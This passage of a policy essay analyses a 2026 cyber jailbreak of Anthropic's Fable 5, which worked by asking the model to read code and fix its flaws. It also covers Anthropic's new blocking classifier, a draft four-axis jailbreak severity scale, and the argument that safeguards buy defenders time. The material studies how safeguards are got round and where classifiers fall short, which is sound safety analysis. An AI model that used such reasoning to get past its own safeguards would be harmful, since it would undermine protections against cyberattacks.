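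In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow, non-universal jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that in further tests Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A set of US organisations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June.

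Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, rather than that it was difficult, because asking a model to fix code takes hardly any skill. This is a stronger defence than difficulty because it doesn't depend on what attackers lack, and anyone with access to the other models and the report can check it. Willison also quotes an assessment that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic shared the White House's report with an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who said the company was not paying her.

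However, the comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If the code contained only simple flaws, even the most capable model could find only those. To show that the same prompts would not unlock more dangerous abilities, testers would have to try them on code with flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, which is good evidence about what happened but weaker evidence about what the technique could do.

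Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own evidence. The classifier therefore does little to stop attackers from finding those vulnerabilities, though it may be more useful if the technique would have worked on harder ones.

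Anthropic does use the difficulty argument elsewhere in the same post, saying that its classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", but it gives no cost. The Amazon technique seems to have been simple, though Anthropic classes it as a minor jailbreak that reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. The claim could still be true of universal jailbreaks, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. But the public had had access to the model for only about three days by then, so most of this evidence has to come from Anthropic's own testers and partners. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

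### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic complained that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

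| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works for a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works almost at once, with little skill in using language models | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public or very easy to find | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

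Attacker skill affects three of these. Discoverability is close to discovery cost. Ease of weaponisation is closer to reuse cost, since Anthropic scores it for someone who already has the recipe. Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, and a jailbreak scores lower on it if it helps only novices, or if an expert has to sort its good results from its bad ones. This is nearly the opposite of the priority in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, where the only concern is help for novices. Anthropic's scale may suit cybersecurity, where novices already have many tools, but it would be a poor fit for biological weapons.

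Scoring discovery separately from reuse is a clear advantage over the Common Criteria total. If a specialist spends months on a jailbreak and reports it privately, it scores zero for discoverability. Once someone posts it, its discoverability score rises to the maximum, but its score for ease of weaponisation need not change. Giving the private jailbreak a zero assumes that nobody else has found it, which a developer can rarely confirm.

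Scores can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would add no capability and would score CJS-0 however easy it was. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably get a similar score.

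This rule is reasonable for judging one jailbreak, since blocking it achieves little if the attacker can switch to another model. It works less well for the industry as a whole. If three companies' models can all be jailbroken to find the same serious flaw, each company can cite the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though fixing all three would take the ability away from attackers. A single badly protected model could lower everyone's scores in the same way. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide what counts as already available.

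Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak can be combined with another, but they may not lower it, so a developer can't later downgrade a critical jailbreak by arguing that few people could use it. But difficulty has already lowered the initial total through two of the four axes, so a devastating jailbreak that is hard to find and use could start too low, and reviewers would have to notice and correct it.

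### The argument that difficulty buys time

AISI's case for making attacks difficult is more modest. It expects safeguards to lengthen the "adaptation buffer", the time before attackers can use a new capability, but not to prevent all misuse. Meanwhile, defenders can put the capability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can become more resilient. The buffer is temporary because the cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly in the past, and not everyone who builds one will safeguard it.

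This argument avoids many of the objections to the difficulty argument because it accepts that attackers will eventually succeed. It requires an estimate of how long they will be delayed, which depends on the fastest route available to them. If two systems have the same dangerous ability and one is easy to jailbreak, stronger safeguards on the other add almost no delay. According to Anthropic's own tests, so many models could already find the simple vulnerabilities in the Amazon report that no buffer was left for them. A buffer could still exist for the flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

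The value of a delay also depends on what defenders do with it. In the invented risk estimate above, novices succeeded 0.20 times a year with an unprotected assistant and 0.05 times with a protected one. If an unprotected rival with the same abilities appears after six months, the safeguards have prevented 0.075 expected successes, and the rate then returns to 0.20. If defenders spend those six months on preparations that then halve the chance of success, the rate rises to only 0.10. They could have made the same preparations without the safeguards, but novices would have been succeeding at the full rate in the meantime. Preparing before the rival appears matters most when even one successful attack would do irreversible damage.

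A six-month delay before attackers gain a capability may be long enough to repair software, but probably not to replace old hospital equipment or stockpile medicines. If preparation takes two years, attackers will have the capability for the last 18 months. A developer who relies on such a delay should compare its expected length with the time a particular defence needs, and check that somebody is building that defence.

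Defenders can use the time before criminals have a comparable model to look for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos 5 for this purpose. The order of 12 June interrupted their work for at least two weeks, even though the concern was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. If the same prompts could have unlocked Mythos 5's abilities, the interruption may have been worth it. If they only produced results that Haiku 4.5 could match, the order shortened defenders' head start and did very little to hinder attackers.
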